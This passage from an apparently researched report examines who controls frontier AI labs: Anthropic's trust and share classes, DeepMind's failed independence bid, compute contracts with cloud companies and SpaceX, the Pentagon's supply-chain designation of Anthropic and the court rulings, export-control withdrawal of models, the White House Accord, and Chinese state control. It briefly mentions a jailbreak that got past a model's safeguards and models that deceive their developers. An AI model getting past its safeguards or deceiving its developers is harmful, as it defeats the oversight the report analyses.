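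The balance will shift toward the trust as founders leave. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard for a hostile investor to replace the board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage.

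Much would then depend on who the trustees are. In October 2026 there were four, with one vacancy. Neil Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, an economist, once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, advises the government on national security. None of them made a career in AI safety, though the prospectus lists it first among the fields of expertise the trust is meant to have. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

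Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the mission but also casts doubt on the trust's independence. The trustees have one regular way to address the public. Their commentary closes Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a self-assessment that the company plans to repeat each year.

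### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to get similar protection after selling their company. Google bought the London lab in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders had asked for two conditions, a ban on military use of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it. Google never published the board's membership.

DeepMind's founders then spent several years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. According to a 2021 report by Parmy Olson in The Wall Street Journal, they proposed an independent legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they believed a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told staff in spring 2021 that the effort had failed.

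DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because Google already owned the lab, and no arrangement could take effect without its consent. The founders could have resigned, but they would have lost the research, the computers and Google's money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt that year. Alphabet had an obvious reason to keep control of the results of research it was funding on that scale.

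Google tied the lab more closely to its business in 2023, when it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis was one of two executives who signed the post explaining the change. He may have changed his mind about military work. But because no outside body protected the 2014 condition, either his change of mind or Google's insistence was enough to end it.

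### Do all these structures yield to money?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all profess to work for humanity's benefit but have very different legal structures. The study was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of large technology companies. Lévesque concludes that all three companies follow the market in the end, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of frontier AI, which forces every lab to keep raising money, whatever its charter requires.

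DeepMind fits this conclusion well. So does OpenAI's removal of its profit caps, since investors wanted them gone and the nonprofit gave up its claim to the largest gains. Anthropic's prospectus also gives it some support. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will not slow its development alone and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. The founders' votes and the trust cannot protect Anthropic from a competitor that moves faster.

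Taken literally, though, "any tensions" is too strong. OpenAI's December 2024 proposal would have ended the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI withdrew it. The nonprofit form was decisive because it gave two attorneys general a say they would not have had over an ordinary company such as Alphabet, which needed no such approval to refuse DeepMind its independence.

In early 2026, Anthropic also risked a contract worth up to $200 million on principle, by refusing to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal is hard to credit to Anthropic's legal structure, because Amodei announced it, no public evidence shows that the trust played a part, and a private company without a trust could have made the same choice. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic attract staff and customers, so its full financial cost is uncertain.

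Three companies are too few to separate the effect of legal structure from that of leadership, timing or money. All three also raised enormous sums. A lab that put its mission first and went without the money would probably have fallen behind the frontier, so it would not appear in this comparison. This makes it hard to tell whether the structures failed to restrain these labs or whether only labs with weak restraints could grow so large.

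The evidence suggests that a legal structure has changed a major decision at these labs when someone outside the company could enforce it and did not need the company's money. The attorneys general met both conditions in 2025. OpenAI's directors had the legal power in 2023 but depended on staff and investors to keep the lab running. Anthropic's trustees don't depend on the company for their wealth, but they have not yet had to dismiss a popular chief executive or, as far as is publicly known, stop a profitable model.

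## Investors, cloud companies and chip suppliers

After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI, but its offer helped reverse the board's decision within days. OpenAI depended on Microsoft. A lab depends on another party when that party supplies something the lab needs and cannot replace in time, such as money, chips, data centres or access to customers.

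A supplier can only influence a lab that depends on it by refusing to sell, raising its price or attaching conditions to the next contract. Unlike an investor with voting control, it cannot replace the lab's directors. The lab can reject the supplier's demands if it is willing to accept the consequences, which are serious when substitutes are scarce. The supplier's threat is also more believable when it would lose little by ending the relationship.

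### Who finances and supplies the labs

The big cloud companies invest in labs that then buy compute from them. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments that Anthropic owes the cloud companies.

| Cloud company | Lab | Investment | Compute the lab has agreed to buy |
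|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% (October 2025) | $250 billion |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion pledged | At least $44.9 billion by 2033 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% (November 2026) | At least $110.0 billion by 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% (November 2026) | At least $121.3 billion by 2033 |

The cloud companies also resell Claude. EconoTimes reports that their marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A cloud company could therefore hurt Anthropic's sales without restricting its access to chips.

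Nvidia, the main chip supplier, also invests in its customers. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The plan was never binding. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $30 billion from Nvidia, $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon, which now backs two competing labs.

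State investment funds from the Gulf own parts of several labs. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. In a message to Anthropic's staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Dario Amodei warned that the hope of further investment could give such investors "soft power" over the company and make later requests harder to refuse. He still favoured taking the money, provided the investment was purely financial, because he thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without it.

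### Anthropic's lease from a competitor

Anthropic's lease from SpaceX makes it dependent on Elon Musk, who controls a competing lab. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

The monthly figure is now out of date because the two companies expanded the deal. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December 2026. Cape Fear Advisors found these terms in Anthropic's prospectus, along with a maximum total of $120.5 billion. Either side can still leave on 90 days' notice, and Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's".

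If SpaceX gave notice as early as it could, Anthropic would lose some of this compute by April 2027 and the rest by the end of May. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The deal has since grown to two and a half times its original monthly rate, so the cost is probably higher now.

SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (Begeek, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month under a similar deal, and that Musk has promised not to sabotage Anthropic. But SpaceX told regulators in June that it could easily rent Anthropic's capacity to someone else or use it for its own models.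 While chips stay scarce, SpaceX would lose less money by ending the deal than its revenue figures suggest.

No public evidence shows that Musk has used the lease to change a decision at Anthropic, though the lease may have changed decisions at his own lab. Udinmwen reports that Musk has sidelined projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine and has warned that renting out chips might pay better than developing new AI.

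### How long contracts create pressure for speed

A lab has to book compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Amodei made this point in December 2025. Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it books too little, and could be unable to pay if it books too much.

Suppliers want guaranteed revenue before they build, so a lab promises them minimum payments. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Slowing down therefore saves little money, because the lab pays as much for chips that sit idle during a safety review as for chips in use.

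Anthropic's customers make few such promises. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic told investors that, to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

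Releasing new models is one of the main ways labs keep customers and win more. Each month a lab holds back a finished model, it pays for compute without the extra sales the model would have brought.

The pressure on research is less direct. In the same six months, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development and $2.4 billion on compute for serving customers. If demand for its existing models exceeded supply, Anthropic could pause a training run and use some of those chips to serve customers. Fixed payments therefore discourage holding back a finished model more than pausing a training run, at least until a competitor's model is clearly better.

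### A worked example

Anthropic's commitments come to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion, or $5.9 billion a month, falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or $5.7 billion a month. If revenue did not grow, these payments would slightly exceed it, even before staff costs.

The bill rises after the first year. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves an average of $9.8 billion a month from October 2027. Revenue must grow by about 73% to cover those payments alone.

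However, Anthropic has large reserves. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, then sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz points out that the company had spent very little of the money it raised before that sale and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than compute were about $5.7 billion, excluding a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. If those costs and revenue both stayed flat, the $211 billion would run out in about spring 2030. Anthropic would lose about $26 billion in the first year and $6 billion a month after that. If revenue instead fell by half at once, the money would run out in early 2029.

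A short delay looks affordable by comparison. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If holding back a model for three months cost the company that much revenue, the loss would be less than 3% of its reserves. The larger risk is that customers who move to a competitor during the delay will not return.

Shareholders may also object well before the money runs out. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. It also warns that a safety failure could lead to lawsuits and lost customer trust, so even investors who care only about profit have some reason to want caution.

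Other labs may have less financial room than Anthropic, whose commitments are about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. In November 2025, Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected its annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of that year. Those commitments were roughly 70 times that revenue.

### Money with conditions

Investors have the most power over a lab just before they hand over the money. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total would drop to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its share in December.

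OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, because the conversion affected Microsoft's existing rights to profits and technology. Microsoft secured its 27% stake, a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and the $250 billion purchase commitment. In return, it gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new compute contracts.

SoftBank's deadline made it expensive to keep the old structure, but investors did not dictate all the terms of the new one. The two attorneys general kept the nonprofit in charge, and SoftBank still paid in full.

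Anthropic's financing has not changed its charter, but it directly rewards growth. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and some of Amazon's money depends on how much chip capacity arrives. The targets are blacked out in the published contracts. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with chips based on Google's designs, will accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% during a breach, and the interest is added to the debt. This gives Anthropic more time to pay but increases what it must eventually earn.

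An investor could tie money to safety tests in the same way. The milestones that Rijo describes concern revenue and chips.

### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had gained various rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to limit the labs' dealings with others. The deals also required the labs to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services, and gave the partners access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for labs to switch suppliers and for competitors to get compute or talent, but did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

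Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether the cloud companies' partnerships with AI labs amounted to mergers. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019, meaning that it could shape the lab's policy without controlling it. Because Microsoft had not since gained control, the authority had no new merger to investigate. In 2024 it had found that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic and that Amazon's deal with Anthropic did not meet the legal thresholds for review.

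The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. But Marciniak notes that the Commission's wider analysis of generative AI treats partnerships, cloud services and access to customers as possible sources of market power.

Merger law was designed to catch one company taking over another, so a decision not to investigate does not show that a lab is independent. These findings also predate the largest contracts, including Anthropic's current deals with Google, Amazon and SpaceX, signed in 2026.

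### How free the labs are

The labs are less dependent on their investors and suppliers than the sums involved can suggest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for Anthropic's business, and together they account for only about 31% of its commitments. Anthropic also buys from SpaceX and from smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda. OpenAI has also spread its purchases across more suppliers since January 2025, when Microsoft stopped being its exclusive cloud supplier. Amazon and Google cannot use their non-voting shares in Anthropic to replace a director who resists their demands.

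Some commitments are also less firm than they look. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments either carries a right to terminate or depends on conditions, such as a supplier raising money or finding a site. Amodei says Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so it can still pay if demand falls short.

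But the conditions that make these contracts easier to get out of also make the compute less certain to arrive. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX can give notice months before most of the conditional capacity is due. Anthropic already spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute contracts in the third quarter, at prices well above those of its long-term deals, and gave this as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss.

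Having several suppliers helps a lab most before it signs a contract. After signing, Anthropic can move new work to a competitor, but it still owes Google and Amazon their minimum payments. It cannot cancel Amazon's contract unless Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Its suppliers are also not fully independent of one another, since SpaceX, Microsoft and the smaller cloud companies all rely heavily on Nvidia. Google is Anthropic's investor, supplier, reseller and competitor, and replacing it in one of those roles would leave the others in place.

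## Governments as customers, gatekeepers and directors

A government can forbid companies from supplying chips to a lab, because it makes and enforces the law. SpaceX could hurt Anthropic by taking back its chips, but it could not forbid other suppliers from replacing them. A government can control an individual lab in four ways: by buying its products, deciding what it is permitted to do, directing its work or owning it.

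As a customer, a government sets terms for its own use of AI and can take its money elsewhere if a lab refuses them. As a gatekeeper, it decides whether a lab may release a model or give foreigners access to it. When it directs a lab, it tells the lab what to build, which chips to use or where its staff may travel. As an owner, it holds shares or board seats and takes part in the lab's decisions.

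Under ordinary regulation, by contrast, a legislature publishes the same rule for every company of a certain kind, and each company can read it before acting. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires all developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks. Officials can still act against a single lab, but only on grounds the law sets out in advance. Even a licence can work this way. A drug company needs approval for each new medicine, but it knows which trials to run and can appeal a refusal.

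The difference matters for safety because a lab can prepare for a published standard. If approval instead depends on what officials think of the lab, the lab may gain more from pleasing them than from making its model safer.

State ownership has played a small part in the United States. Gulf state funds hold minority stakes in several labs, and the US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, without a seat on its board. The clearest American examples of state control come from government purchasing and permitting.

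### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers and let them use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these bans as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means to enforce the bans.

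In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

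Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

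The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so his announcement, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from its main suppliers of compute. The formal designation he signed on 3 March was narrower, covering Claude's use in the Pentagon's own systems and in work for the Pentagon.

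This wider threat mattered much more than the Pentagon's own spending. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned roughly that much each day. A lab with that many other customers can do without the government's business, but not without its suppliers.

### The Pentagon's reasons and the terms others accepted

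The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools within the law, and that a company should have no veto. It also feared that a company might interfere during an operation. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

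Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may turn down the government's business, but that commanders can't be sure they can rely on a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said during the dispute with Anthropic that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the department would have lost little in practice by accepting Anthropic's bans on these two uses, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them.

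Other labs accepted the Pentagon's standard. xAI had agreed to it for classified work before Hegseth's deadline, according to press reports, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's contract allows all lawful purposes. Under the terms it published, the Pentagon may not let the model independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately using the model for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

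OpenAI's limit on weapons no longer applies if the Pentagon changes its policy, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed in the contract. The Information reported in April that Google had also agreed to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose. Google's contract included wording against both uses but gave the company no veto over the Pentagon's decisions.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March in separate courts, with different outcomes.

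| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be the source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Designation set aside | Designation in force, request for rehearing pending |

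In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had first justified the label by suggesting that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military was using it. By the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin doubted that the government's fear was real. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a threat, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin also barred several agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

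The D.C. Circuit, which has sole authority over designations under the 2018 Act, had already refused in April to suspend the label while it heard the case. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin treated this opacity as common to all such models, while Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas, who formed the majority in September, accepted it as part of the case against Anthropic.

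The September majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk under the 2018 Act without any bad motive. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. The judges said they did not disagree with Lin's reading of Section 3252, because that section defines the risk more narrowly than the 2018 Act does. Both rulings can therefore stand, though they differ sharply on why the government acted.

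On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which reproduces the docket, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018, and Morse expects it to take this case too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The label still applies, and by early October the Pentagon had told the BBC that it no longer used Anthropic's products.

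### Did the dispute make AI less safe?

The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for keeping limits that the lab defended partly on grounds of reliability, and gave the work to labs with looser terms. That lowered caution in military contracts. It is harder to say how much danger this added, because Anthropic's bans were unenforceable promises and the Pentagon has its own rules on human judgement in the use of force.

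The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may have wider effects than the lost contract. Anthropic had argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions. By that reasoning, a lab that openly trains its model to refuse some military tasks could count as a supply-chain risk, even if its motives are good.

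Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the 2018 Act for deceptive acts such as sabotage. She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. Any buyer may do that, and doing so would have put much less pressure on other labs' safety rules.

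### Permission to release a model

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that called for a "voluntary framework" under which labs would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) says the final version was narrower than many in Washington had expected. The order also set up a clearinghouse for labs and operators of critical infrastructure to work together on software flaws. It expressly creates no mandatory licence, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

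Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. A lab that cannot check every user's nationality can obey such a ban only by blocking all users. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

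The government acted out of fear for national security. The trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. In April, Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations for cyber defence. If the public could now unlock similar abilities in Fable 5, the government had a good reason to act before hackers did. Amazon invests in Anthropic and resells its models, so it is unlikely to have raised a false alarm to hurt a competitor.

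Critics objected mainly to how the government made the decision. Transformer found no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind it, and wrote that the government's quarrel with Anthropic made the government's motive hard to judge. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the measure a "standardless export letter". He noted that Amodei had himself argued that month for letting the government block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic and its critics in government therefore agreed that the state should be able to stop a release, but disagreed about what evidence and procedure it should need.

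The legal basis was also doubtful. A contributor to the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that potential access to answers a model has not yet written does not fit the usual definition of an export. Listing model weights as a controlled item might have given the government a firmer basis, but in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have listed them.

OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. It had not planned this restriction and imposed it at the White House's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default but called it the best way to work towards a wider release.

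The White House's request to OpenAI was not an order, but Anthropic's models were still offline at the time, so OpenAI had recently seen what might follow if it refused. A government that can use one law to withdraw a model can often get companies to agree to requests that the law doesn't cover.

### Licensing without published rules

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls it "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions*, Conner's (2026) analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, also describes a "de facto" licensing system, in which labs need approval in practice though no law requires it. Conner writes that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether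 it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce a request for information about the secret framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release it in early November.

Critics disagreed about whether the government should do less or more. RANE warned that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that an administration could use its power over a lab's revenue to extract concessions, including restrictions on speech. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the June order laid useful foundations but should have been mandatory.

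These interventions probably improved safety in one respect. They delayed public access to two very capable sets of models, and a delay gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can use the same abilities. Anthropic had chosen to do something similar with Mythos in April, so officials are not alone in favouring a limited first release.

The benefit depends on whether officials can recognise a dangerous model, and the government had little time to build that skill. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed and called the result an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Without a published threshold, Anthropic could not have known before launch which test Fable 5 had to pass. Other labs could learn little from the model's withdrawal except to stay on good terms with the White House.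 The government also focused mainly on hacking and foreign access, rather than other dangers such as models that deceive their developers.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration made its expectations more public on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not just machines far beyond human ability. That same day, Trump told federal agencies to adopt the term, without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

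On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the safety controls and audits the companies had promised. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The Accord sets no fines for companies that break it and gives nobody the right to halt a training run or a release. This makes it weaker on paper than OpenAI's safety committee, which can block a release. The schedule is also odd, because an auditor who starts in December may have to wait a month for the minimum standards to judge the company by. Each company will also choose its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient.

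The promise to form a safety team changes little at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have employed safety researchers for years. It could matter more at SpaceX, whose AI lab released Grok 4 before publishing the model's safety report. An outside audit would be a more useful change if the auditor could see internal records and publish its findings, because outsiders now depend largely on what the labs choose to disclose.

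The administration had reasons to prefer a voluntary agreement, which needed no vote in Congress, could cover chips as well as models by including Nvidia, and fitted its policy of opposing AI regulation. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had described that policy in June as a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The Accord at least gives the six signatories the same deadlines.

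The lack of formal penalties may also matter less than it would in an agreement among companies alone. The same government has withdrawn one signatory's models and persuaded another to limit a release, so the companies have reason to fear informal punishment. But such punishment is selective, and if the White House overlooked a broken promise by a company it liked and acted against one it disliked, the Accord would reward loyalty more than safety.

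### How China directs its labs

The US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act to direct Anthropic but did not do so. China's party-state (the government and the Communist Party that runs it) routinely directs its labs.

Since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the Chinese public an AI service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 testing standard, a model must refuse to answer at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It must also uphold "core socialist values". The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The James Madison Institute argues that registration turned into licensing and gave the state a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may output.

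Registration is mainly meant to control the content that models produce for the public. Registration also requires testing before release, and the standard covers discrimination and violations of people's rights. But the 2023 rules exempt research and internal use, so a lab can train and use a dangerous model privately without this review.

Chip policy serves another purpose, independence from American suppliers. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. A month earlier, it had reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that technical problems forced the company to return to Nvidia's. This probably slowed DeepSeek down, but for reasons unrelated to safety.

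The Chinese state also limits the movement of people and money. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports, and that provincial officials screened investors before they could meet the lab's leaders. State bodies hold 1% stakes, or "golden shares", in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The ByteDance stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

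China has so far relied more on promises to address dangers from the models themselves. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a government-backed industry alliance, promising to set up safety teams and test their models for risks. These commitments are voluntary, like the American Accord.

Founders can still decide a great deal within these limits. Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek through his hedge fund, and company records in early 2025 showed that he held about 84% of it. No shareholder could stop him from pursuing AGI or publishing his models' weights. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the American embargo on advanced chips. Since then the Chinese state has gained influence over his access to chips and investors, and over his staff's foreign travel, without needing a majority of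 his shares.

A Chinese founder's control also lasts only while the authorities tolerate it. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Within days, the authorities stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from selling shares to the public, and in January 2023 Ma gave up voting control of Ant.

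## How funding decides which questions are studied

A government that wants to stop a dangerous model depends on researchers to find out that it is dangerous. Funders influence which questions researchers study, and therefore which dangers anyone looks for. This influence is called agenda setting. It differs from biasing results, which means influencing the answers researchers reach.

Funding can make a field misleading even when every paper in it is sound. Tobacco companies promoted research into how asbestos causes lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so the research could be honest and correct, but it drew attention away from cigarettes. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial distraction". They also describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to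 favour its products, without interfering in their work. Makers of drugs for irregular heartbeats did this, and the scientists they supported often became prominent without having to change their minds.

Peer review offers little protection, because reviewers see only the papers that someone had the means to write.

### Grants, jobs, access and compute

Grants are the most visible way for funders to set a research agenda. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced grants in August 2026 for 14 outside projects to test, challenge or build on policy ideas the company had published in April. Recipients can disagree with those ideas, but their work starts from a list that OpenAI wrote.

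Hiring has a longer-lasting effect, since researchers who join a lab usually work on its questions for years. Chesterman and Loy note that it also takes them away from universities.

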